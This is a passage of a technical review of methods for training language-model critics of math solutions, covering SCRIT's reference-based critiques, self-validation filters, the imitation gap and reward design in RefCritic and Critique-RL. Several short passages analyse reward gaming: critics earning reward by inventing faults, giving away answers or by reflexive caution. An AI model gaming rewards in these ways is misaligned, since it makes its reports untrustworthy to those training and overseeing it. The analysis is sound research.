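Tang and colleagues compared the contrastive critic with a direct critic and a bug-injection critic, using the same problems and solutions for each. The bug-injection critic first inserts an error into a correct solution, then criticises the altered version. In each case, they trained Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct on the resulting critiques.

| Training critiques | Critique-correction accuracy (%) | Error-identification F1 (%) |
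|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 53.0 | 37.8 |
| Contrastive, 10,000 examples | 56.8 | 40.2 |
| Contrastive, 170,000 examples | 58.3 | 45.1 |
| Direct, where it levels off | 55.1 | 38.7 |
| Bug injection, 170,000 examples | 49.0 | Unstable |

The contrastive critic did best on both measures and was still improving at 170,000 examples. It beat the direct critic by 3.2 points in accuracy and 6.4 in F1. Both gaps are much larger than the differences Tang and colleagues found when they changed only the model that wrote the student solutions, so the ranking is probably real even without error bars.

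The reference seems to matter most for locating errors. Direct critiques gave about 40% of the contrastive critic's gain in accuracy (2.1 of 5.3 points) but only about 12% of its gain in F1 (0.9 of 7.3 points). This makes sense if the direct critic can often repair a solution by solving the problem again but has trouble locating the student's error.

Tang and colleagues attribute the direct critic's results to rubber-stamping. This fits the plateau, since more examples of shallow approval would not teach the model much. They say the contrastive critic avoids the problem because analysing the reference first helps it understand the concepts and strategies before it writes a critique. Both explanations come from reading individual critiques. It would be stronger evidence to count how often each critic approved a step that people had marked as wrong.

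In bug injection, the model knows which error it inserted, which should give the critic an advantage, but Tang and colleagues found that the errors were too simple and repetitive, mostly basic arithmetic mistakes and confused variables. In one example the model misunderstood a basic property of absolute values, and in another it used the wrong price range. In the counting problem, a model might change 33 to 34 and get 34 + 20 − 6 = 48. A critic could learn to catch that slip and still miss the overlap in solution A, where every number is correct.

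That explains why bug injection might teach the model little, but not why accuracy fell 4 points below the original model's. Perhaps training on so many simple errors made the model worse at looking for others, though the experiment doesn't test this. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) gives some reason to doubt that more realistic errors would be enough. The researchers studied the errors their models tended to make and inserted similar ones into 20% of the training solutions, but the models still did not learn to correct themselves. However, these models were learning to solve problems, not to criticise other solutions.

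The result also provides little evidence about errors that people insert. CriticGPT's contractors tested their bugs on an existing critic, but the errors that SCRIT's model invented were not tested this way. Bug injection also replaces the students' real mistakes with artificial ones, so its poor score could come from the change in the solutions or the change in the critiques.

The comparison between the direct and contrastive critics is cleaner, but they still differ in several ways. The contrastive critic is given a worked solution and the final answer, and it writes an analysis before judging any step. Any of these could account for some of the gain. The final answer, 47, is enough to reject solution A, and writing an analysis first might help even without a reference.

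Filtering also complicates the comparison, because the contrastive results in the table combine the effects of the reference and the filter. At 10,000 examples, when Tang and colleagues skipped the step that removes bad critiques, the contrastive critic's F1 was only 37.2%, slightly below the original model's. The reference alone therefore did not make the model better at locating errors at that scale.

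Two further critics would help separate these effects. One would get only the correct final answer instead of a full reference solution. Yeadon and colleagues already have a prompt that supplies this answer and warns that a solution can reach it despite an earlier false step. The other critic would use the answer to write its own reference solution before judging the student's, as *ProJudge* (2025) trains its models to do. If the answer alone worked as well as a full reference, a team could stop collecting reference solutions and avoid the faulty steps some of them contain. If a self-written reference worked as well, the team would still need reliable answer keys but wouldn't have to pay for other models or people to write the solutions.

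## Filtering out critiques that do not hold up

Even with a reference solution in view, a model can write a critique that finds no error in any step and still rejects the answer. Solution A to the counting problem adds 33 and 20 and so counts the multiples of 15 twice. A critique of this kind might read:

> Step 1 is correct. There are 33 multiples of 3 up to 100. Step 2 is correct. There are 20 multiples of 5. Step 3 is correct, since 33 + 20 = 53. However, the final answer of 53 is wrong. The correct answer is 47.

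The verdict is right, but only because the critic could compare 53 with the answer in the reference. A model trained on such critiques would learn to approve every step and then give a different answer, without learning how to derive it. Tang and colleagues added a filter called self-validation, mainly to remove these critiques.

### The self-validation rule

The filter takes the correction t from the end of a critique and gives it to the direct critic, along with the problem p. The direct critic, g, sees neither the student solution nor the reference. The critique c gets the value

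v(c) = 1 if g(p, t) = (1, −1), and v(c) = 0 otherwise.

In other words, SCRIT trains only on critiques whose corrections the direct critic finds fully correct.

The rule suits the critique above because a correction keeps every step that the critic approved. The correction here would contain the step 33 + 20 = 53 and then give 47 as the answer. A direct critic might miss the double counting in solution A, but noticing that 53 is not 47 takes much less skill.

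In one of Tang and colleagues' examples, the critic failed to identify step 12 as the first error in a solution to a trigonometric equation. Its correction led to a conflicting answer, so the filter rejected the critique. In another, the critic found that step 3 mishandled a continuity requirement, corrected the step properly, and its critique passed the filter.

Checking the correction also catches some critiques that name the right step for the wrong reason. In a problem about handshakes, a critic picked the same step as the human annotators but misunderstood the mistake, and its correction gave 22 handshakes instead of 12. A filter based only on the step number would have kept that critique.

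The direct critic works without the reference solution, so the filter can also reject a correction that reaches a wrong answer by following an incorrect reference.

### What gets through

Of the 665,000 problem-solution pairs, 342,000 (51.4%) yielded a critique that passed. The share depended heavily on the problem:

| Problems | Pairs that passed (%) |
|---|---|
| GSM8K | 91.8 |
| Orca Math (elementary problems) | 77.6 |
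| Olympiads | 27.1 |
| One distinct answer from the seven models | 91.7 |
| Seven distinct answers | 15.5 |

The 91.7% is a little puzzling, since a problem with only one distinct answer should not have both a right and a wrong solution. Mistakes in sorting solutions into right and wrong may explain some of these cases. Pass rates depended much less on which model wrote the student solution than on the problem, ranging from 48.9% to 57.4% across models.

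Tang and colleagues then kept equal numbers of the surviving critiques of right and wrong solutions, 170,000 in total. If they discarded only as many as this balancing required, then of the 332,000 critiques in each group, about 85,000 had survived in one (26%) and about 257,000 in the other (77%). The smaller group is presumably the critiques of wrong solutions, because a correction can leave a right solution unchanged. If so, roughly three out of four critiques of wrong solutions failed, even though the critic was given a reference solution.

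The filter also shifts the data towards easy problems. If it were applied to equal numbers of GSM8K and olympiad pairs, 77% of the remaining pairs would be from GSM8K. Some of this shift comes from removing real mistakes, which a model makes more often when it corrects a harder solution. But the direct critic may also reject sound olympiad arguments that it can't follow, and the pass rates do not separate these two causes.

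### How much the filter helps

With 10,000 training examples, removing self-validation lowered critique-correction accuracy from 56.8% to 56.0% and error-identification F1 from 40.2% to 37.2%. Changing which model wrote the student solutions moved F1 by up to 1.7 points and accuracy by up to 0.6 points, so the 3.0-point drop in F1 is stronger evidence for self-validation than the 0.8-point drop in accuracy.

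It makes sense that F1 drops more, because a critique that approves every step and then rejects the answer is a bad example of how to locate an error, even though the answer it ends with is often right.

However, some of the gain in F1 may come from the filtered set having easier problems, since choosing easier problems raised F1 by 2.1 points even with the filter in place. A fairer comparison would be to train on unfiltered critiques with the same mix of difficulty as the filtered ones. If F1 stayed near 37%, that would suggest the gain comes from removing critiques that do not hold up rather than from easier problems.

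Tang and colleagues also note that most of the errors their critic identified occur in early steps, as do most of the errors that human annotators marked in ProcessBench. This is weak evidence that the critiques are correct, since two sets of error positions can have a similar distribution even if they differ on many individual solutions.

### Bad critiques that pass

The direct critic is an odd choice of filter, because its tendency to approve wrong steps is the reason SCRIT uses references. It also reviews corrections that the same model wrote, so it may miss its own mistakes.

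*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) gives some idea of how such approvals happen. It classifies the reasoning of judges and critics on puzzles and programming problems. One type is "frame inheritance", where a critic accepts the author's way of setting up a problem and checks the solution only against that setup. Where critics wrongly approved a solution, 85–100% of the reviews showed this pattern. For one pairing of weaker Qwen models, reviewers also called 30–75% of the correct rejections lucky, because the judge hadn't done the work to justify them.

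Yeadon and colleagues' physics results for Qwen2.5-72B suggest how weak the filter could be. The model objected to 34% of flawed solutions and 26% of sound ones. If it objected to corrections at the same rates, and half of them were flawed, the filter would reduce the flawed share only to 47%. But it would also pass between 66% and 74% of corrections for every kind of problem, whereas SCRIT's pass rates range from 15.5% to 91.8%. SCRIT's filter is therefore responding to differences between problems, though these could be differences in difficulty as well as in the soundness of the corrections.

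Even a perfect direct critic would let some bad critiques through, because the rule ignores the comments, the verdict and the error step. Suppose a critique of solution A marks step 1 as wrong because 100 ÷ 3 is not a whole number, then copies the reference, 33 + 20 − 6 = 47, as its correction. The correction is sound, so the critique passes, and the model learns to mark a correct count as wrong. SCRIT's instruction to follow the student's approach up to the error doesn't prevent this, because no steps come before step 1.

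The same thing can happen with solution B, which counts in blocks of 15. A critic that rejects the blocks because the reference doesn't use them can replace them with the reference's three counts and pass. SCRIT could catch this with little extra work by comparing the critic's verdict with the label it has already given solution B, which is correct. The comparison would also catch a critic that approved all of solution A and returned it unchanged as the correction. It would not catch the false objection to step 1, because there the critic misdiagnoses the error but still reaches the right verdict.

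Human checks of the Critic-CoT data show that such mismatches are fairly common. Zheng and colleagues examined 100 critiques of wrong solutions from GSM8K and 100 from MATH, all of which had passed a filter based on the answer key. The corrections were flawless in 97 of the GSM8K critiques and 96 of the MATH critiques, but only 86 and 85 identified both the first error and the reason for it. At least 11 critiques in each set therefore paired a flawless correction with a wrong or incomplete diagnosis. Copying can't be the only cause, because the GSM8K critics had no reference to copy. A model can also misdiagnose an error and then solve the problem correctly by itself.

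### Hints that leave no trace

When one of GPT-4-Turbo's critiques for Critic-CoT failed the answer-key filter, Zheng and colleagues sampled another, up to 16 times. This gets more data from hard problems, but the extra data may be worse. Suppose a critic never finds the true error in a solution, but each attempt has a 5% chance of reaching the right answer anyway. Over 16 attempts, the chance that at least one flawed critique passes the filter is 56%.

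On MATH, Zheng and colleagues also gave the critic hints. To save retries in the first round, they put the reference in the prompt for a wrong solution from the first attempt onward, with a note that the solution might contain a mistake. For a right solution, they stated in the prompt that all the steps were correct. In the second round, the newly trained critic made up to 16 attempts without a hint. If those failed, GPT-4-Turbo made up to 16 more with a hint.

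The trained critic would not be given hints when used, so the researchers tried to keep mentions of them out of the critiques. They instructed GPT-4-Turbo not to mention a reference or a hint, then used a second prompt to have it delete phrases such as "According to the reference".

Deleting the phrase doesn't always remove the dependence. Consider this comment on solution A:

> According to the reference, the total should be 47, so step 3 is wrong.

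Without its opening phrase, the comment reads "The total should be 47, so step 3 is wrong." The 47 still comes from the reference, but a reader can no longer tell. A model that learns to write this sentence from the problem and the student solution has to guess the total or work it out without showing how. The edit also makes the comment harder to filter out, because a search for the word "reference" no longer finds it.

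The deletion does no harm when the comment contains a complete reason:

> According to the reference, step 3 is wrong because the sum includes 15, 30, 45, 60, 75 and 90 twice.

Anyone can check this from the problem alone, with or without the opening phrase. So a filter for dependence should test whether each objection follows from the problem and the student's steps. The wording matters much less.

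A hint can also influence a critique that never contained a telltale phrase. A critic told in advance that every step is correct only has to write plausible approval. In the human check, 8 of 100 MATH critiques that approved a right-answer solution had missed a wrong step, compared with none on GSM8K, where the critic had no hint. The hint may not be the cause, though, because right-answer solutions contain wrong steps more often on MATH than on GSM8K.

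### Other ways to filter

SCRIT could check the correction's final answer against the answer key, as Critic-CoT does. This takes almost no compute, and a persuasive but wrong argument can't influence it. But a critic shown a wrong reference may follow it to the same wrong answer as the key, and the correction would then pass. Self-validation might catch that correction. If the critic instead ignores the wrong reference and solves the problem correctly, self-validation may accept the correction, but its answer won't match the key. Requiring both checks would therefore remove most of the critiques built on wrong references, but it would also leave even fewer hard problems. Neither check would detect a false diagnosis paired with a copied correction.

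A separate model can write the correction from the critique, without seeing the reference. *Enhancing LLM Reasoning via Critique Models with Test-Time and Training-Time Supervision* (2024) gives a second model the problem, a flawed solution and the critique, and asks for a corrected solution ten times. It keeps the critique only if more than 30% of the corrections are right. Requiring just one success would be too lenient, because the second model might solve the problem despite a bad critique. Crowdworkers checked five random samples of 100 from the retained data and judged 1.2% to be of low quality. *MMC* (2025) also uses ten corrections per critique, for problems that include images, and *RefCritic* (2025) uses the success of such corrections as a training reward.

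This tests the diagnosis better, because a critic can no longer pass by copying the reference into its own correction. For SCRIT, a team would have to hide the original correction from the second model. It would also have to hide the final answer, 47, wherever the comments state it, or the second model could work towards it.

The 30% threshold also means little unless we know how often the second model succeeds without a critique. When Saunders and colleagues had models improve their answers with and without critiques, improving the answers directly and picking the best attempt was a strong baseline. If a model corrects solution A in four out of ten attempts both with and without a critique, the critique has shown no benefit but would still pass. A filter could run both conditions and keep only critiques that raise the success rate. That would double the number of correction attempts, and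 it would still be of little use for problems the second model always solves.

Another option is to write several critiques of the same solution and keep one only if they all agree on the first error step. SCRIT often has several correct solutions to a problem, so each critique could use a different reference. An objection based only on one reference's approach would then be unlikely to recur. But requiring agreement favours the model's most common judgement, even if it is wrong. If a critic approves a particular wrong step 80% of the time and correctly rejects it 20% of the time, three independent critiques will all approve it in 51% of cases and all reject it in 0.8%.

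*ScalePRM* (2025) repairs critiques that SCRIT would discard. A second pass checks the verdict on each step for missed errors and false objections, and a third combines the original critique with the review. The method needs no answer key. Repairing critiques could keep some of the hard problems that SCRIT loses, but the reviewer may make the same mistakes as the model it reviews.

Catching the false objection to step 1 of solution A requires a check on the objection itself. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) introduced such a check because a model trained to score proofs could earn full reward for the right score while inventing faults. A second model, the meta-verifier, judges whether the reported faults exist and whether they justify the score. In SCRIT, a similar model could read the student solution and the comments, without the correction, and check whether 33 is the wrong count.

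*AdvancedMathBench* (2026) sets a stricter standard: when a proof contains a fatal error, its meta-verifier accepts a critique only if the critique correctly identifies the first fatal error that experts marked. Having experts mark every training solution would bring back the human labour that SCRIT is meant to avoid, but a few hundred marked solutions would be enough to measure how many false diagnoses each of the less strict filters accepts.

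## Training the critic to work without the reference

SCRIT's next step is to train the model on the 170,000 critiques left after filtering and balancing.

### The fine-tuning step

In each training example, the input is the problem p and the student solution s, and the target is the comments e, the conclusion l and the correction t. Tang and colleagues leave out the reference solution. They also leave out the reference analysis, which only a critic with a reference has to write.

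The first version of the paper by Tang and colleagues gives the loss as a negative log-likelihood. In slightly simpler notation, it is

L(θ) = −Σ log f_θ(e, l, t | p, s).

Here θ stands for the model's weights, the sum runs over the training examples, and f_θ(e, l, t | p, s) is the probability the model gives to the whole critique. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so the log-probability of a critique is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each given the input and the tokens before it. With logarithms to base 2, a token adds 0.07 bits to the loss if the model gave it probability 0.95, and 4.3 bits if the model gave it probability 0.05.

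Tang and colleagues train the critic for one pass over the data in batches of 256, or about 660 weight updates, with a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶. Training takes several hours on 32 A100 GPUs.

All tokens have equal weight in the loss. The verdict and step number take up only a few tokens, while the comments and correction can run to hundreds, so most of the training goes into imitating explanations and worked solutions. The trained critic also gives its verdict after the comments but before the correction, so it has to judge a solution before it has written out a correct one. The contrastive critic could do this easily because it already had the reference.

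### Why the trained critic learns an average

Solution B counts the integers from 1 to 100 that are divisible by 3 or 5 in blocks of 15. Its second step, that each block contains 7 of them, is valid. Suppose 60% of the possible references use subtraction (33 + 20 − 6) and 40% use blocks. Suppose also that the contrastive critic tends to wrongly flag methods that differ from the reference, so that it flags step 2 with probability 0.95 with a subtraction reference and 0.10 with a block reference.

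The trained critic gets the same input in both cases, so it can't tell which reference a critique was based on. The loss is lowest if it objects at the overall rate, so it objects to a valid step 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 61% of the time.

Real references can differ by more than this. *Learning from Own Solutions* (2026) notes that several solutions to the same problem may contradict each other in their reasoning even when their answers are verified.

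Hossain, Kousar and Tourni (2026), in *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning*, prove the general result for models that solve problems, and the same steps work for critics. Write x for the input (p, s) and q(c | x, r) for the probability that the contrastive critic writes critique c with reference r. Its average over the references it might have had is

q̄(c | x) = Σ_r P(r | x) q(c | x, r).

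The expected loss on x is −Σ_c q̄(c | x) log f_θ(c | x), which equals

H(q̄) + KL(q̄ ‖ f_θ).

The entropy H(q̄) measures how unpredictable the average critic is, and training can't change it. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how far the trained critic is from that average, and is zero only when the two are the same. The best critic without a reference is therefore the average of the critic with one.

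The loss that remains has two parts:

H(q̄) = E_R[H(q(· | x, R))] + I(C; R | x).

The first part is the contrastive critic's own variation when the reference stays the same. The second is the mutual information between the critique and the reference given the input, or how much easier the critique would be to predict if one knew the reference. In the example, the decision to object has an entropy of 0.965 bits. The contrastive critic's own variation accounts for 0.36 bits, and the other 0.605 bits are mutual information, which the trained critic can't learn. (Hossain and colleagues train on the teacher's probabilities instead of on text it has written, so in their version the mutual information is the whole of the remaining loss.)

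An average critic writes one kind of critique or the other, not cautious critiques that balance the two references. Of the critiques that object to step 2, 93% (0.57 out of 0.61) came from a subtraction reference, so a typical objection will be worded as confidently as the contrastive critic's. If the trained critic always takes the more probable option, it will object every time.

Averaging does no harm where the references agree. For example, Solution A adds 33 and 20 without subtracting the overlap. If the contrastive critic objects with probability 0.95 whichever reference it is given, the trained critic can learn to object with probability 0.95 too, and the mutual information for that decision is zero. Tang and colleagues assume that valid solutions share concepts and strategies, which amounts to assuming that the mutual information is small.

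*One Teacher, Many Views* (2026) points out that in standard self-distillation a single complete reference determines the target at every point. SCRIT's actual training likewise pairs each student solution with one randomly chosen reference, so the model never compares two critiques of solution B. The averaging happens instead across similar problems, to the extent that the model treats them alike.

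The filter can also change the average. If 30% of the false objections to step 2 and 90% of the approvals passed, the share of critiques that object would fall from 61% to 34%. But a false objection can also pass with a copied correction, and if objections and approvals pass equally often, the share stays at 61%.

### Privileged information and the imitation gap

*One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026) traces training with hidden information to Vapnik and Vashist, who introduced learning using privileged information in 2009. In their method, the extra information shows which training examples are difficult and is not used in the final decision. Lopez-Paz and others later showed that distillation, where one model learns to reproduce another's outputs, is a special case of the same framework. SCRIT relies more on its privileged information than the 2009 method did, because its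 critic imitates text that the reference solution helped to shape.

Robert and Qader credit Weihs and others with showing, in 2021, that imitation can produce poor behaviour when the expert acts on information the learner lacks, a problem called the imitation gap. Suppose an expert can see through two closed doors and always opens the one with a prize behind it. A learner who copies the expert but can't see through doors will open each door half the time. There might be a window to look through first, but the learner never sees anyone use it because the expert doesn't need it.

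A critic can skip useful work in the same way. The contrastive critic has the answer 47, so it doesn't need to list the integers from 91 to 100 to check the end of solution B. If it doesn't list them, the trained critic gets no example of how to check that step without a reference.

Some cases from robotics are more encouraging. In one that Robert and Qader describe, a driving agent learned with access to the exact layout of the scene, and a second agent learned to copy it using only a camera. This worked because the second agent could recover from the image what the first one knew. In another, the learner was trained to regenerate the hidden information from its own history. Robert and Qader conclude that privileged information is safe when the learner can reconstruct it from the inputs it has after training. A critic would therefore need to work out enough of a correct solution to judge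 the student's.

Several papers from 2026 describe this problem in language models. *DemoPSD* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports a proof by Yang and others that the mutual information between the hidden solution and the next token is positive, so the student can never fully match the teacher, "regardless of capacity". It also warns that the student may learn shortcuts that depend on the hidden answer, a risk that also applies to critics.

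### Information or computation

The phrase "regardless of capacity" is too strong for some kinds of hidden information. A well-posed counting problem has only one correct answer, and anything that follows from the problem adds no mutual information once the problem is given, however long it takes to work out. If the only hidden information is that the answer is 47, the mutual information given the problem is exactly zero. Seeing the answer saves the critic some computation, but a capable enough critic could match the contrastive critic perfectly without it.

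In discussing their own proof, Hossain and colleagues accept that a sufficiently capable student could in principle infer something about a problem's solution from the problem, because each problem in their data has one fixed solution.

In SCRIT this holds for the answer but not for the choice of reference. However good a critic is at mathematics, it can't work out which solution Tang and colleagues drew, so no critic can recover the 0.605 bits in the example. It doesn't need them, because the validity of step 2 doesn't depend on the draw, and a perfect critic would approve the step every time. The trained critic learned its error here from the critiques, and a larger model trained on the same critiques would learn it too.

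The useful parts of the contrastive critic's output follow from the problem and the student solution. Anyone can work out from these that the total is 47, or that solution A counts the multiples of 15 twice. For these parts, the reply is right that a capable enough critic could manage without the reference, but the critic would still have to work them out itself.

*Competence, Not Accuracy* (2026) models a judge that doesn't have the answer as silently solving the problem again. In the simplest version, the judge accepts a solution only if its answer matches the judge's own, so a judge that solves 60% of problems would accept about 60% of correct answers. The paper also assumes that the judge's mistakes are independent of the mistakes in the solution. Lu and colleagues' results suggest that this is optimistic when the judge and the solver come from the same family of models.

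However, *Competence, Not Accuracy* exempts tasks that allow a quick local check, such as checking one step of a proof. A critic can confirm that there are 33 multiples of 3 up to 100 without solving the whole problem. A critic that checks each step can therefore sometimes do better than its own problem-solving would suggest, which is a good reason to train it on comments as well as verdicts.

How much the critic learns to compute depends on what the comments contain. Suppose a student claims that each block of 15 has 6 qualifying integers, and the contrastive critic has a block reference. It could write either of these comments:

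> Step 2 is wrong. Each block has 7 such integers, not 6.

> Step 2 is wrong. The integers are 3, 5, 6, 9, 10, 12 and 15, which makes 7, not 6.

Both comments are true and follow from the problem, but only the second shows how to get the 7. A model that learns from the first has to produce the 7 without writing out any working. *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search* (2026) cites earlier work showing that finding an error can require explicit reasoning. Critiques that skip the reasoning may therefore be hard to imitate even when they contain no hidden information.

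Two changes to SCRIT would let the trained critic reconstruct some of what the reference supplied before it gives a verdict. The first is to put the correction before the comments, much as Srivatsa and colleagues had their models rewrite the student's solution before looking for the error. The second is to replace the missing reference analysis with one the model writes from the problem alone, and to include that in the target. Tang and colleagues' published experiments include neither change.

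### What experiments on solvers show

Most of the evidence on whether ability closes the gap comes from training models to solve problems. In on-policy self-distillation, a model writes a solution from the problem alone. A frozen copy that also has a reference solution then gives probabilities for each next token, and the model learns to match them. The averaging result applies here too, but the model learns to continue its own solution, not to judge someone else's.

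Hossain and colleagues cut off unsuccessful solutions at various points and had the model continue from there with different kinds of help. The table gives the percentage of continuations that reached the right answer:

| Extra help | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37 | 50 |
| Prompt with an empty reference | 37 | 41 |
| Final answer only | 61 | 59 |
| Full reference solution | 77 | 67 |

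The reference's advantage over no help fell from 40 points in the smaller model to 17 in the larger one, as one would expect if the reference mainly saves computation. But the prompt with an empty reference lowered the larger model's score by 9 points, so the prompt itself seems to hurt performance. The reference's advantage over an empty one fell only from 40 points to 26.

The final answer alone provided more than half of the benefit in both models. Hossain and colleagues also tried the reasoning without the answer, on problems where the answer didn't appear elsewhere in the text. This raised the success rate by 13 points in the smaller model and by 1 point in the larger one.

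These results give little evidence about finding errors. In the training runs that supplied the solutions, about nine in ten unsuccessful solutions hit the length limit without giving an answer, so "recovering" from one may only mean finishing it.

In *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, Qiu and Agarwal (2026) tested error recognition directly in models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. With the reference solution, the models solved 41–64% of problems they had failed in twelve earlier attempts, compared with 0–3% without it. When the models continued from a partial solution with a confirmed error, the reference raised their success rate from 49–66% to 75–89%.

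Qiu and Agarwal then had the models classify partial solutions as correct so far or not. Even with the reference, the models detected only 13.0–25.5% of the partial solutions that contained an error, and the two larger models did worse with the reference than without it. The true detection rates may be somewhat higher, because between 3% and 21% of the responses were unreadable and counted as wrong. Still, a reference clearly can help a model solve a problem without helping it find a student's mistake.

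Applying the solver results to critics is therefore risky. Those results apply most directly to SCRIT's correction, which is a solution, and much less to the comments and the error step. SCRIT's own results also suggest this risk, though at small scale, since training on 10,000 unfiltered contrastive critiques did not improve the model's F1.

The result shouldn't discourage people too much from trying larger critics, though. Srivatsa and colleagues found that references helped much larger models locate errors, although those models never had to decide whether there was an error. Qiu and Agarwal's partial solutions also stop before the final answer, so the critic can't compare final answers, which is the easiest way to use a reference.

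Qiu and Agarwal also found that the teacher's reasoning could matter more than its reference. The largest gains came when the teacher used a mode that allows extended thinking and the student answered without that mode. In this setting, students scored higher when their teachers had no reference than when they had one, by 15.2 points at 4 billion parameters and 8.6 points at 8 billion.

Part of SCRIT's gain may similarly come from compressing longer reasoning into a shorter critique, because the trained critic learns to produce the comments without the analysis that preceded them.

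*VASPO* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to evaluation. It gave a reference solution to a value function, which estimates the chance that an unfinished solution will end in the right answer. The reference improved predictions late in a solution but made them worse near the beginning. This suits a critic poorly, because most first errors in SCRIT's data come early. But a value function predicts success rather than whether a step is valid, so it should still give a high estimate to a solution with an error the model is likely to fix. It also avoids the imitation gap, because it has the reference throughout training and is not used afterwards.

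Results about scale may not carry over from solvers to critics either. Hossain and colleagues found that standard self-distillation improved solvers' accuracy by 3.05 points at 1.7 billion parameters, 1.98 at 4 billion and only 0.14 at 8 billion. Stronger models can do more without the reference, so they have less to learn from it. In SCRIT, by contrast, training raised F1 more for the larger critic, by 7.3 points at 72 billion parameters compared with 5.7 at 32 billion. Two sizes can't establish a trend, but the gains suggest that critics of this size still had plenty to learn.

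### Judges whose teachers work without the answer

SCRIT and the MATH part of Critic-CoT train a critic that sees no reference on critiques from a model that saw one. In *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, Liu and Wang (2026) argue against this approach for training judges. Their judges score responses to instructions using a list of criteria called a rubric. In some earlier methods, a teacher wrote the rubric after comparing a preferred response with a rejected one, and a student model then learned to write rubrics from the instruction alone. Liu and Wang object that a student can reproduce a target only from information in its own input.

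Their teacher therefore gets only the inputs the student will have. It writes a rubric from the instruction and scores the two responses separately, without being shown which one people preferred. Liu and Wang use the preference only afterwards, to keep the examples in which the preferred response scored higher. This left 30,310 of 41,388 examples (73%).

The resulting 4-billion-parameter judge was more accurate on average than 8-billion-parameter judges that used the earlier kind of rubric. It can also run code to check requirements such as word limits, and it scores each response separately, so its higher accuracy may not be due to hiding the preferences.

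Filtering by preference still lets some hidden information into the data. If the teacher guesses on a set of difficult pairs, half of its guesses will pass, and all of those will be confident and correct. The student can't learn to guess right from them, but it may learn to sound confident. At least the reasoning in these examples never relies on a fact the student lacks.

A team could apply the same approach to SCRIT by having the direct critic write several critiques of each solution and keeping those that pass a check against the answer key. The trained critic would then imitate only reasoning that the model had produced without a reference. But Liu and Wang used a stronger model as the teacher, while SCRIT has only the model being trained. If that model finds a certain kind of error once in a hundred attempts, this approach will yield very few critiques that catch it, while a reference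 might make them common.

Tang and colleagues' comparison of contrastive and direct critiques favours the reference. Giving the direct critic several attempts at critiquing each solution, and putting both sets of critiques through the same filter, would test Liu and Wang's argument more closely.

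## Turning the comparison into rewards and token-level signals

SCRIT uses a reference solution to produce critiques for a model to imitate. Comparing a solution with a reference, or just with an answer key, can also produce a score that serves as a reward in reinforcement learning. The model writes its own outputs and becomes more likely to write ones like those that scored well. Some researchers have trained critics this way. Others have trained solvers, the models that write the solutions, and kept the critic fixed, so their results apply to critics only indirectly.

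### Rewarding the verdict and the repair

*RefCritic* first trained a critic by imitation, fine-tuning Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on about 10,000 critiques from a larger reasoning model, all with the right verdict. On problems from AIME 2025, a difficult American mathematics competition, verdict accuracy rose from 51.8% to 80.6%. But when the solver used these critiques to revise its solutions, its accuracy was 15.0%, barely above the 14.4% without a critic. The critic often reached the right verdict through flawed reasoning, and its advice was vague.

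Even the 80.6% is below the roughly 86% that a critic would score by rejecting every solution, since the solver gets only 14.4% of these problems right.

The team then trained the critic with two rewards. Let k be 1 if the student solution matches the answer key and 0 if it doesn't, and let y be the critic's verdict. The rewards are

R_verdict = 1 if y = k, and 0 otherwise;

R_repair = the share of revisions that reach the right answer if y = k = 0, and 0 otherwise.

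The total reward is R_verdict + λR_repair. The solver writes eight revisions for each critique, and only the critic's weights change. Suppose the critic rejects solution A, which leaves out the overlap and gets 53, and six of the eight revisions reach the correct answer, 47. With λ = 1, the critic earns 1 + 0.75 = 1.75. It earns nothing if it approves solution A. For solution B, which is correct, it earns 1 for approving and nothing for rejecting.

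The critic can therefore earn up to 2 on a wrong solution but only 1 on a right one, which favours rejection in doubtful cases. If half the revisions would succeed, rejecting has the higher expected reward whenever the chance of an error is above 40%, rather than 50%.

Revisions are expensive to generate, so the team trained for 600 steps with λ = 0 and then for 300 with λ = 1. The table gives the solver's accuracy after revision, with Qwen2.5-14B as both solver and critic:

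| Critic | AIME 2025 | AIME 2024 | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 14.5 | 13.7 | 45.8 |
| Fine-tuned on critiques | 15.0 | 15.2 | 46.6 |
| Verdict reward, first stage only | 18.5 | 19.1 | 51.4 |
| Verdict reward in both stages | 19.6 | 21.7 | 53.6 |
| Verdict reward, then both rewards | 21.2 | 23.0 | 55.7 |

Most of the gain came from the verdict reward, and the repair reward added only 1.3 to 2.1 points. With a stronger reasoning model as solver and critic, the second stage changed accuracy by +1.2, −0.7 and −0.1 points on the same benchmarks.

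Training also made the critics much better at locating errors, although the rewards contain no information about individual steps. On ProcessBench, average F1 rose from 49.7 to 68.0 for the Qwen critic and from 68.8 to 77.1 for the critic based on the reasoning model. SCRIT's larger critic scored 50.0 in the same table. A separate model read each critique to find the step the critic rejected.

A likely reason is that the critics learned to check more. The Qwen critic's outputs grew from about 500 to 3,500 tokens, and the other critic's from 3,000 to 8,000. But the untrained reasoning model already scored slightly higher than the trained Qwen critic, so part of the Qwen critic's gain may come from a general habit of reasoning at length.

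The team removed from the fine-tuning data any critiques that risked giving away the solution, but the reward formulas contain no penalty for giving it away. A critique that just states the answer can therefore receive as high a reward as one that explains the error.

### Why repair alone is a poor reward

Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Critique-RL*, tested what happens when a critic's reward depends only on the revision. They kept the solver fixed and trained the critic on GSM8K with three different rewards:

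| Before → after revision | Revision reward | Change reward | Correction reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong → right | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Right → right | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Wrong → wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Right → wrong | 0 | −1 | 0 |

The revision and change rewards made the critic too cautious. The solver made fewer correct solutions wrong but did not get much better at fixing incorrect ones. The correction reward had the opposite effect. Each reward made the critic better at judging one kind of solution, correct or incorrect, and worse at judging the other.

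The table partly explains this. For any one solution, the change reward is the revision reward minus a constant, so both rank the possible critiques in the same order. The solver gets about two-thirds of GSM8K problems right unaided, so a critic that leaves every solution alone earns about two-thirds of the maximum revision reward. Under the correction reward, the critic gains 1 for repairing a wrong solution and loses only 0.2 for spoiling a right one, so it makes sense to suggest changes freely.

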